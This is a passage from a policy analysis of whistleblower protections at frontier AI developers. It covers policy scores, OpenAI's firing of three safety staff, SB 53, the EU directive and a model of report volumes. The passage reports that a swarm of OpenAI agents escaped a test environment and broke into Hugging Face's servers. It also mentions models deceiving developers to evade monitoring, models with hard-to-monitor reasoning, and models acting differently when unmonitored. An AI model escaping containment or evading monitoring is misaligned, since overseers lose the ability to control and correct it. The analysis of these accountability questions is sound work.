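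The noncompliance route is of little use to the researcher, because the RSP gives the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. If they have approved his project, he could report noncompliance only if the company missed a required step. For example, if the two executives justify going ahead largely by arguing that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company skipped that approval, he could report a breach.

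He has another route that doesn't require a breach. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on its draft Risk Reports, looking for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide, and they must then pass it to the board and the trust with their decision. A well-argued objection could therefore reach the directors even if both executives disagreed with it. But the reports come out only every three to six months, so the experiments might be well under way before anyone asked for his opinion. The report's drafters may use the feedback to revise it, but the RSP doesn't require anyone to answer the objection.

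The unpublished policy may help him too. In its answers to the institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic ticked a box stating that its reporting policy explicitly covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken, including scenarios where humans lose control of a model. This fits his case. But when Anthropic later described the internal policy, it mentioned only violations, and the survey answer doesn't show who would read his report or what they would have to do about it.

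### What the other developers publish

Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which covers employees and the extended workforce, sets out channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. Google DeepMind gave the Future of Life Institute much more detail in 2025. It said staff can report to a board member, a compliance officer, HR, an outside party or a regulator, and that the policy covers breaches of the safety framework as well as credible concerns where no rule has been broken. It also chose the strongest available answer on deadlines, under which the company acknowledges a report within seven days, provides updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and staff have a right to go to the board or to regulators if it misses those deadlines.

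If those answers are accurate, both the engineer and the researcher could report and would have better promises of a reply than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But Google disclosed only its answers to a questionnaire, and the policy itself could contain conditions and exceptions that multiple-choice answers leave out.

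Meta gives staff a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and summarises it in its public code of conduct. In 2026 it told the institute that it was developing a further protocol for AI. This would let employees anonymously report breaches of Meta's safety framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. All reports would eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The engineer's case clearly fits. The researcher's fits if he can show that the danger is specific, which is difficult when he is worried about what an unsupervised model might do over several weeks. The Chief AI Officer might also have approved the plan he was objecting to. Meta's description of the protocol mentions no route to the board.

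xAI has published no policy. In the 2025 survey it listed only violations of law among the concerns its policy covers. Staff could take these to a manager, HR, the legal department or a regulator. They could report anonymously, but xAI specified no technical measures to protect their identity and no deadlines for a reply. The engineer would have a route inside the company only if the missing filter also broke a law, and the researcher would have none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), xAI does say that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

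Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud comes closest to having a public policy. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations of law, the code or related company policies to a compliance officer, and bans retaliation. The institute found no public policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. Either company may have an internal policy. The institute also found that none of the three has published a safety framework, so an engineer there would have no public promise to compare with the empty log. The French developer Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it.

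The institute does not grade Microsoft, but it cites the company, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large firm that is open about its whistleblowing system, for instance by publishing annual statistics. None of the graded AI developers publishes as much, though it remains unclear how Microsoft would treat a report about one of its models.

### How the policies score

The institute scored eight developers' policies in November 2025 and released the results in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* on 2 December, the same date as Cumming (2025). It used 29 criteria, each worth zero to ten points. Most come from the EU's whistleblower directive, guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce, and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, and the institute added some for AI. It drew on public documents and survey answers, and gave zero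 points wherever it had no information.

The criteria fall into five groups:

- **Channels and coverage:** who can report and about what, whether they can easily find the policy, whether investigators can communicate with an anonymous reporter, and whether complaints about senior executives have a separate route.
- **Protection:** confidentiality, bans on retaliation, and limits on non-disparagement agreements.
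- **Investigation:** an impartial recipient, deadlines for replies, enough expertise, and a right of appeal.
- **Governance:** published measures of how well the system works, secure records, training and outside audits.
- **AI provisions:** protection for reporting breaches of safety frameworks, poor risk management or the deception of evaluators, and for telling AI safety bodies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
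|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall, November 2025** | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

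The Future of Life Institute's overall scores match a plain average of the five groups, so each of the four AI criteria makes up 5% of the total, while each of the eight criteria on channels makes up 2.5%. In July 2025 the institute gave ISO 37002 a score of 8.35, so even the best companies fell well short of an ordinary corporate standard. They lost most of their points on investigation and governance, which cover what happens after someone reports.

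Anthropic's noncompliance policy and OpenAI's revised policy both appeared after the November scores. As a result, Anthropic's score for making its policy accessible rose from zero to ten. Meta's overall score more than doubled, but some of that gain probably reflects new information rather than better protection. Fortune reported that in December 2025 Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Meta had started to answer by the following summer.

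Some of the individual scores are hard to reconcile with the policies. In July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way communication with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score from 5.4 to 5.6. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, although it promises these only for reports of misconduct. If the institute had judged those two items only on OpenAI's track for AI safety concerns, OpenAI's score would have fallen to about 4.6. Anthropic got zero for a separate route for complaints about executives, although its RSP promises that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. Errors or judgement calls of this size mean that the order of the top three companies tells readers very little. The gap between those three and xAI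 or DeepSeek is much more reliable, at least as a measure of what the companies disclose.

Other reviewers have ranked the policies differently. AIWI, a nonprofit, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. It also compared published texts, which puts Google at a disadvantage that the institute's survey largely removes. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, noted that OpenAI's revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and could pressure other AI companies. By July 2026, none of the other developers the institute grades had published a full policy.

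All the companies scored zero on measuring whether their systems work, which would mean tracking outcomes, delays, appeals and reporters' satisfaction. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its system, and notes that the company has informally shared some information about the system's use. Anthropic already has to prepare quarterly updates on noncompliance reports for its board. It could publish the number of reports, the share that investigators substantiated and the typical reply time without revealing who reported or what they saw.

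## Who is protected if the company retaliates?

OpenAI promises in its policy that nobody will suffer for raising a concern in good faith. On 1 October 2026, it fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which would not break its promise. The promise doesn't settle which reason is true, so somebody outside the company has to decide, usually a court.

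### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute followed a serious security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

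On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected a leak, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on what the company did next. In September its security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, reportedly in disappearing messages. The company suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

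Each of the three describes a different reason for the firing. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.

Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning and spot bad plans in it. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

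OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a letter of 8 October to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said it had damaged their work on limiting designs that nobody can monitor. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to embed outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations.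 They also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

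### What nobody has shown

OpenAI hasn't said which documents or messages broke which policy. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but many people use them just to be careful, and once the messages are gone neither side can easily prove what they contained. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, it would help explain why the company took the matter so seriously, but it doesn't show who sent the information or to whom.

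The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, whereas Korbak and colleagues write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear rule against sharing model designs but no clear rule about what to tell an evaluator it had invited in. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so in his case the dispute may be over what counted as sensitive.

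The three have not proved that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Their work on safety makes retaliation plausible, but it also gave them unusual access to secrets and many contacts outside the company, so they had more chances than most employees to break a rule on handling information. OpenAI's agreement with their recommendations is weak evidence against retaliation, since a company can endorse a recommendation and still dislike the people who keep making it.

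*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three people it fired had shared, with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. No answer appears to have become public by early December, and none of the three appears to have sued. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Nolan describes both as inquiries into safety and security more generally.

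Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would have delayed the release of the models. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. If the account is accurate, they warned people who had the power to act and nothing changed, a problem that protection from retaliation would not have fixed.

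### Earlier firings, and the price of leaving

OpenAI had fired someone in similar circumstances in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal reports that he disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had given him a warning for sending board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him over the concerns he raised.

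In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to release erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

A series of cases like this is weak evidence of retaliation. A company with many safety staff will sometimes fire one for ordinary reasons, and that person may sincerely believe the real reason was something else.

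A company can discourage warnings without firing anyone. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could make up most of what they owned. A non-disparagement agreement of this kind forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret, so someone who had left over safety could break it just by saying publicly that the company was careless.

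When the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would release former employees from the clause. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because they couldn't know that the company wouldn't carry it out. In the earlier calculation, where an employee speaks if *p* × *B* exceeds *C*, the agreement could add hundreds of thousands of dollars to *C* even if OpenAI never sued.

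The dispute helped prompt the "Right to Warn" letter that June. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that ordinary whistleblower law protected them too little because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The same summer, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter telling OpenAI that the public had to be able to trust its employment practices as well as its safety testing.

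Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, by contrast, obtained an order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Most people who sign such agreements may do so voluntarily, but an employee who signs on leaving may not know what she will later want to warn about.

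### What an employee must prove in California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state's law matters more than most. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. To win a retaliation case under it, a fired employee has to get through roughly these steps:

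1. She must be a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. She must have told the right person. The law accepts the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.
3. She must have had reasonable cause to believe one of two things, either that the developer's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer had broken SB 53's own rules on safety frameworks and disclosure.
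4. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing.
5. The company can still win, but only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

The critical safety incidents in the first step include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An engineer who guards the weights against theft is probably covered. It is less clear whether someone who spends one afternoon a month on such work is covered, and the statute sets no minimum amount of time.

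All three people OpenAI fired would probably pass the first step, because safety was their job. The second step is much harder for them, because METR and Redwood are neither government bodies nor part of OpenAI. Disclosures to them therefore aren't protected, even though OpenAI had invited them in. Soon after the firings, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this didn't make the dismissals right.

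A case would therefore have to rest on what the three told people inside OpenAI. Balesni says that he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives. If he warned them of a specific danger and the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. But a general argument that models are becoming harder to monitor may not be specific enough for the third step. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for the slowdown that many AI employees later petitioned for, so she could claim that her views counted against her. But supporting a slowdown is not in itself a report of a danger or a violation. If her case did reach the last step, it would matter a lot whether OpenAI had kept other employees who opened the wrong email and admitted it.

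SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it requires developers to tell these employees about their rights. The largest developers must run an internal process through which a covered employee can report anonymously and get monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

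Only covered employees are entitled to use this process, but a reporter who has to show that she is covered reveals something about herself, and on a small safety team that could be enough to identify her. The simplest solution is to let everyone use the process without asking whether they are covered.

### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers many more people. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former workers, and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. It also protects people who help someone make a report, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer because of it. Retaliation can reach colleagues. In 2021, Alibaba fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault, and also dismissed ten others who had publicised the matter inside the company, according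 to the Future of Life Institute.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before then, someone reporting on an AI developer had to find a breach in another area the directive covers, such as product safety or consumer protection. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through it. For about eight months, the office was inviting reports on the AI Act from people whom the directive did not yet clearly protect.

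The directive also requires less proof from the reporter in court. In California, she has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, while in the EU she has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves otherwise. A company that said it fired someone because it no longer trusted them would have to prove that it had a justified reason unconnected with the report. The directive forbids bad references and blacklisting as forms of retaliation, which matters to people who have already left.

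The directive sometimes also protects people who go public, for example when nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 contains nothing similar. But the directive doesn't protect somebody who has found a danger and can't connect it to a breach. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which leaves some room for argument. A missing bioweapon filter could well breach the AI Act, because the Act requires companies that put the most capable models on the European market to assess and reduce severe risks. The researcher who objects to weeks of unsupervised experiments would find it harder to show a breach, since much of the work a company does with a model purely for research falls outside the Act.

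The directive works through national laws, which vary, and it would do little for someone employed and fired in San Francisco. Two people on the same team, one there and one in Paris or Dublin, could therefore see the same danger and have quite different rights. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models may reduce the difference slightly. Companies that sign it describe how they meet the AI Act, and its examples of a healthy risk culture include publishing the whistleblower policy and telling workers about it every year.

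U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and independent contractors nationwide, apparently including former ones. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department took too long. Those who won could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

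The act is still a proposal, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The act wouldn't have clearly protected Korbak's conversations with METR either, since it covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company.

### Four people and one missing filter

Suppose four people learn that the bioweapon filter on the contractor pipeline is off, and each reports it to the company or to a public authority. The first is a safety researcher who helped build the filter. The second is a product engineer who, like the storage engineer with the empty log, has no safety duties. The third is a contractor who works for the data-labelling vendor. The fourth is a former employee who remembers that somebody switched the filter off for a week.

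| | SB 53 | California's general whistleblower law | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes, if a law was broken | Yes, if the AI Act was breached | Yes |
| Product engineer | Probably not | Yes, if a law was broken | Yes, if the AI Act was breached | Yes |
| Contractor | Probably not | Doubtful against the developer | Yes, if the AI Act was breached | Probably |
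| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the AI Act was breached | Probably |

In California, the product engineer is better protected than she would be under SB 53 alone. The state's older, general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of state or federal law, whether or not such reporting is part of her job. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be violating SB 53. So if the framework commits the company to filtering all traffic, the general law would protect her for reporting the gap, even though she isn't a covered employee under SB 53.

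She loses that protection if the framework covers only traffic from the public. The danger is the same, but the company has broken no law, so only a covered employee can rely on SB 53's separate protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore does the most harm at companies whose frameworks promise the least. It also means an employee has to read her employer's framework closely to find out whether she can safely report that the filter is off.

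The contractor has a different difficulty because she works for the vendor, while the danger is at the developer. California's general law may stop the vendor from firing her for going to the authorities, but it is much less clear that the law stops the developer from telling the vendor to take her off the project. If she is self-employed, she may have no protection under either California law. The EU directive explicitly covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it treats the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation.

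A company can't fire a former employee, but it can sue her over a confidentiality agreement, block her from selling shares or give her a bad reference. SB 53 forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making protected disclosures, which should help a safety researcher who signed one before leaving. But the law's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, so a court might have to decide whether she is still covered when she reports something a year after leaving. US federal trade secret law helps a little by giving anyone immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't help if switching off the filter was dangerous but legal.

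### Should protection be narrow or broad?

Supporters of narrow coverage can point out that protection from retaliation is a strong right, because once an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to meet a demanding standard of proof. Somebody who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety report first and then make the company defend the firing in court. That risk is small if a few dozen employees are covered, but if several thousand are covered, the developer might have to treat many ordinary dismissals as possible lawsuits. California's expert report on AI policy acknowledged that broader coverage costs more.

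Secrecy is another reason for caution, because competitors and governments would like to steal AI developers' secrets. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Each additional person who can lawfully take information out of the company could leak it, and security staff may find it hard to tell a whistleblower from a spy before investigating.

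This second argument, however, is mostly about who may *receive* a report rather than who may make one. A product engineer who tells her manager or the company's own hotline that the filter is off hasn't leaked anything. If she tells the attorney general, she is informing an office that has legal duties and doesn't sell models. A legislature could protect everyone who works at a developer while keeping the list of recipients as short as it is in SB 53.

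The argument about lawsuits is better, but the other steps already limit the problem. A bad employee who invents a danger has no reasonable cause to believe in it, and a company that documented her poor work before she reported can show why it fired her. California also accepts this risk for every employee who reports a violation of law, and it isn't obvious why a court would find it harder to recognise a false report of a catastrophic danger than a false report of an unpaid tax.

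Broad coverage is also easier to understand. A rule that protects everyone who works for a developer takes one sentence to explain, but an employee may need a lawyer to tell her whether she is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk." Many insiders told AIWI that they didn't understand their own companies' reporting systems. Someone who is unsure whether the law covers her will probably assume that it doesn't, and so will still fear retaliation.

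Narrow coverage also lets the employer influence who is protected, because the company writes the job descriptions. If it moves a researcher it finds troublesome from the safety team to a product team, her next warning may fall outside SB 53, even if she keeps the same knowledge and access. She could claim that the move was retaliation, but only if she had already made a protected report.

The hardest question is whether the law should protect conversations with outside evaluators. Bullock's doubts are reasonable, because unrestricted protection would let any employee hand a company's designs to any private group that calls itself a safety organisation. But regulators may lack the expertise to judge a claim about, say, a model's hidden reasoning, and an evaluator such as METR may have it. Lawmakers could allow disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators bound by confidentiality. That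 would have given Korbak and OpenAI a clearer rule to argue about, but it would not have helped anyone who shared material with a researcher outside the list.

Even the broadest of these laws mostly provides a remedy after the harm is done. A fired employee may wait years for a judgment, with no salary and a reputation for suing her employer. The law also can't do much about the ordinary losses that the MBA students in Milliken and colleagues' study feared. If a colleague stops sharing early results with an employee who reported a risk, that is probably legal, and she might struggle to prove it happened.

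## If everyone may report, how much of what arrives is useful?

Protecting more people should bring in more reports, but a common objection is that most of the extra ones will be worthless. How much this matters depends on how many people can see a danger, how willing they are to report it, and how well someone sorts the reports. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these factors interact.

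### Twenty witnesses or three specialists

A hypothetical AI developer has 4,000 staff and one serious hazard, such as a missing bioweapon filter, which twenty of them are in a position to notice. Each of the twenty independently has a 5% chance of reporting it during the year, so the company receives one true report on average. The chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one true report.

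Meanwhile, 1% of all staff raise a false alarm, so 40 false reports arrive with the one true one. A reviewer reads everything and passes 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones to investigators. On average, 0.8 true reports and four false ones get through, so about one in six of the reports investigators see is true, up from one in 41 before review. But the reviewer also rejects some true reports, so the chance that investigators hear of the hazard falls from 64% to about 56%.

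Now suppose the company lets only its 100 safety specialists report. Three of them can see the hazard, and because looking for hazards is their job, each reports it with a probability of 30%. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, slightly higher than with twenty other employees. If specialists raise false alarms at the same 1% rate, the company gets one false alarm a year instead of 40.

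This works only if the specialists can see the hazard. If none of them ever opens the storage logs, the chance is zero. If they can see half of the company's hazards, their average chance of catching one is 33%, and they would need to see about 98% of them to match the open channel. An open channel can also include specialists. If three of the twenty witnesses are specialists who report at 30% and the other 17 report at 5%, the chance rises to 86%. In this example, a specialists-only rule therefore lowers the chance from 86% to 66%, even when the specialists can see everything.

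The calculation overestimates the open channel in one respect, because people at work tend to keep quiet together. Suppose that in half of all years nobody reports anything because everyone is afraid, perhaps after the company has fired someone outspoken. In the other years, each witness has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5% per person and one true report a year, but the chance of getting at least one in a given year falls from 64% to 44%.

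| Who may report | Chance of at least one true report | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone; 20 ordinary witnesses | 64% | 40 |
| Everyone; the 20 witnesses share the same fear | 44% | up to 40 |
| Everyone; 17 ordinary witnesses and 3 specialists | 86% | 40 |
| Specialists only; 3 can see the hazard | 66% | 1 |
| Specialists only; none can see it | 0% | 1 |

Shared fear also makes extra witnesses much less valuable. The chance that at least one speaks would be 87% with forty independent witnesses but 49% with forty who share a fear, and no number of them could raise it above 50%. Specialists have this problem too, perhaps to a greater degree, since three people on one team with one manager may well all speak or all stay silent. If so, the chance of hearing from any of them is 30% rather than 66%.

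### What arrives at company hotlines

No leading AI developer publishes figures that could replace these invented ones. The largest collection of figures from other companies is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and report-management software, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

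The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate so far. For a company with 4,000 staff, that would be 66 reports a year. The middle 80% of organisations received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, or roughly 12 to 540 a year for a company of that size. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the typical company probably has a lower rate than the median suggests.

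Most of these reports have nothing to do with catastrophes. Almost half concern how people behave at work, while accounting and auditing make up 2.3%. Over the years, the category for matters that fit nowhere else has included complaints about too few snacks in the break room and feral cats in the car park. An AI developer that opens a channel for safety concerns should expect some unrelated complaints too.

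In the median organisation, investigators found that 44% of the allegations they resolved were at least partly correct. Comparing this with the one in 41 in the example is misleading, because rude managers and stolen equipment are common, and the person reporting them has often seen the event. The example has only one hazard to find, so even careful employees will produce mostly false alarms. When a danger is rare, a low share of true reports is weak evidence about the quality of the people reporting it.

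Investigators confirmed reports about physical danger more often than most other reports. They confirmed 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property and 64% of reports about health and safety, compared with 48% of those about incivility. This offers some encouragement that ordinary staff can recognise danger. But an investigator can check a blocked fire exit by looking at it, whereas it may take weeks of experiments to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring.

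Confirmation rates also varied with how people reported. At the median, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators confirmed 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, or investigators may be unable to ask them enough questions, since only 31% of them went back to check for a reply. Reports that reached the company by other routes, mostly in person, were confirmed most often, at 60%. NAVEX's figures therefore somewhat support OpenAI's preference for ordinary conversation, although people who raise something face to face have probably checked their facts first.

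Evidence from public companies suggests that accepting reports only from people who saw the problem themselves is a poor way to reduce false alarms. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes more than two million reports to over 1,000 American public companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Stubben, Burris and colleagues write in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers were also more likely to act on them. One possible reason is that people pass on a colleague's story only when it seems serious and believable. Someone who wasn't involved may also describe events more calmly. If a contractor tells the storage engineer that the model has started answering questions about pathogens, the engineer should be able to report it.

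### Unsubstantiated does not mean false

A substantiation rate depends partly on how companies classify reports, so a 44% rate doesn't establish that the other 56% were false alarms. NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that investigation proves inaccurate, and it excludes cases where investigators had too little information to decide. But people at each company make that judgment, and they won't all draw the line between "inaccurate" and "we couldn't tell" in the same place. The Australian companies regulator, ASIC (2025), found large differences between companies in both substantiation rates and investigation times. Some of those differences may reflect how companies investigate more than how accurate their employees are.

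Investigators confirmed only 16% of reports of retaliation in 2025. Many employees may be mistaking an ordinary bad review for retaliation. Retaliation is also hard to prove, because the manager can usually offer another reason. And the company may be reluctant to confirm it, because doing so could expose the company to a lawsuit. The percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

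The storage engineer's report would also be hard to classify. Even if it turns out to be a false alarm about the filter, she has found a real fault in the logging, which would keep the company from noticing if the filter did stop. One investigator might close the report as inaccurate, while another might count it as partly correct. Neither outcome means that she lied. A deliberate lie, an honest mistake and a true report that nobody can prove could all be labelled "unsubstantiated". They call for very different responses, and punishing people for all of them would mostly frighten those who report honestly.

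### Two people and 12,000 tips

Some reporters send far more than anyone can use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, takes tips from the public and pays for those that lead to large penalties. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from just two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a law firm's analysis, puts their total for 2023 at about 7,000 and everyone else's at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of the rapid growth in total tips from 2023 to 2024 therefore came from two people.

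The SEC is an unusual case because it pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects and accepts tips from anyone in the world. An AI developer's internal channel would do neither, but a few persistent employees could still send most of the reports at a small company. The remedy is to count reporters as well as reports, and to move a prolific sender's latest message down the queue unless it contains something new. Excluding everyone else would make little sense when two people caused the problem.

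Full anonymity makes this harder, because the company can't tell whether fifty messages came from one person or fifty. The outside firm that runs the hotline could solve much of the problem by giving each reporter a lasting code name, so that the company knows when two reports share an author but not who the author is.

### Do companies that receive more reports do better?

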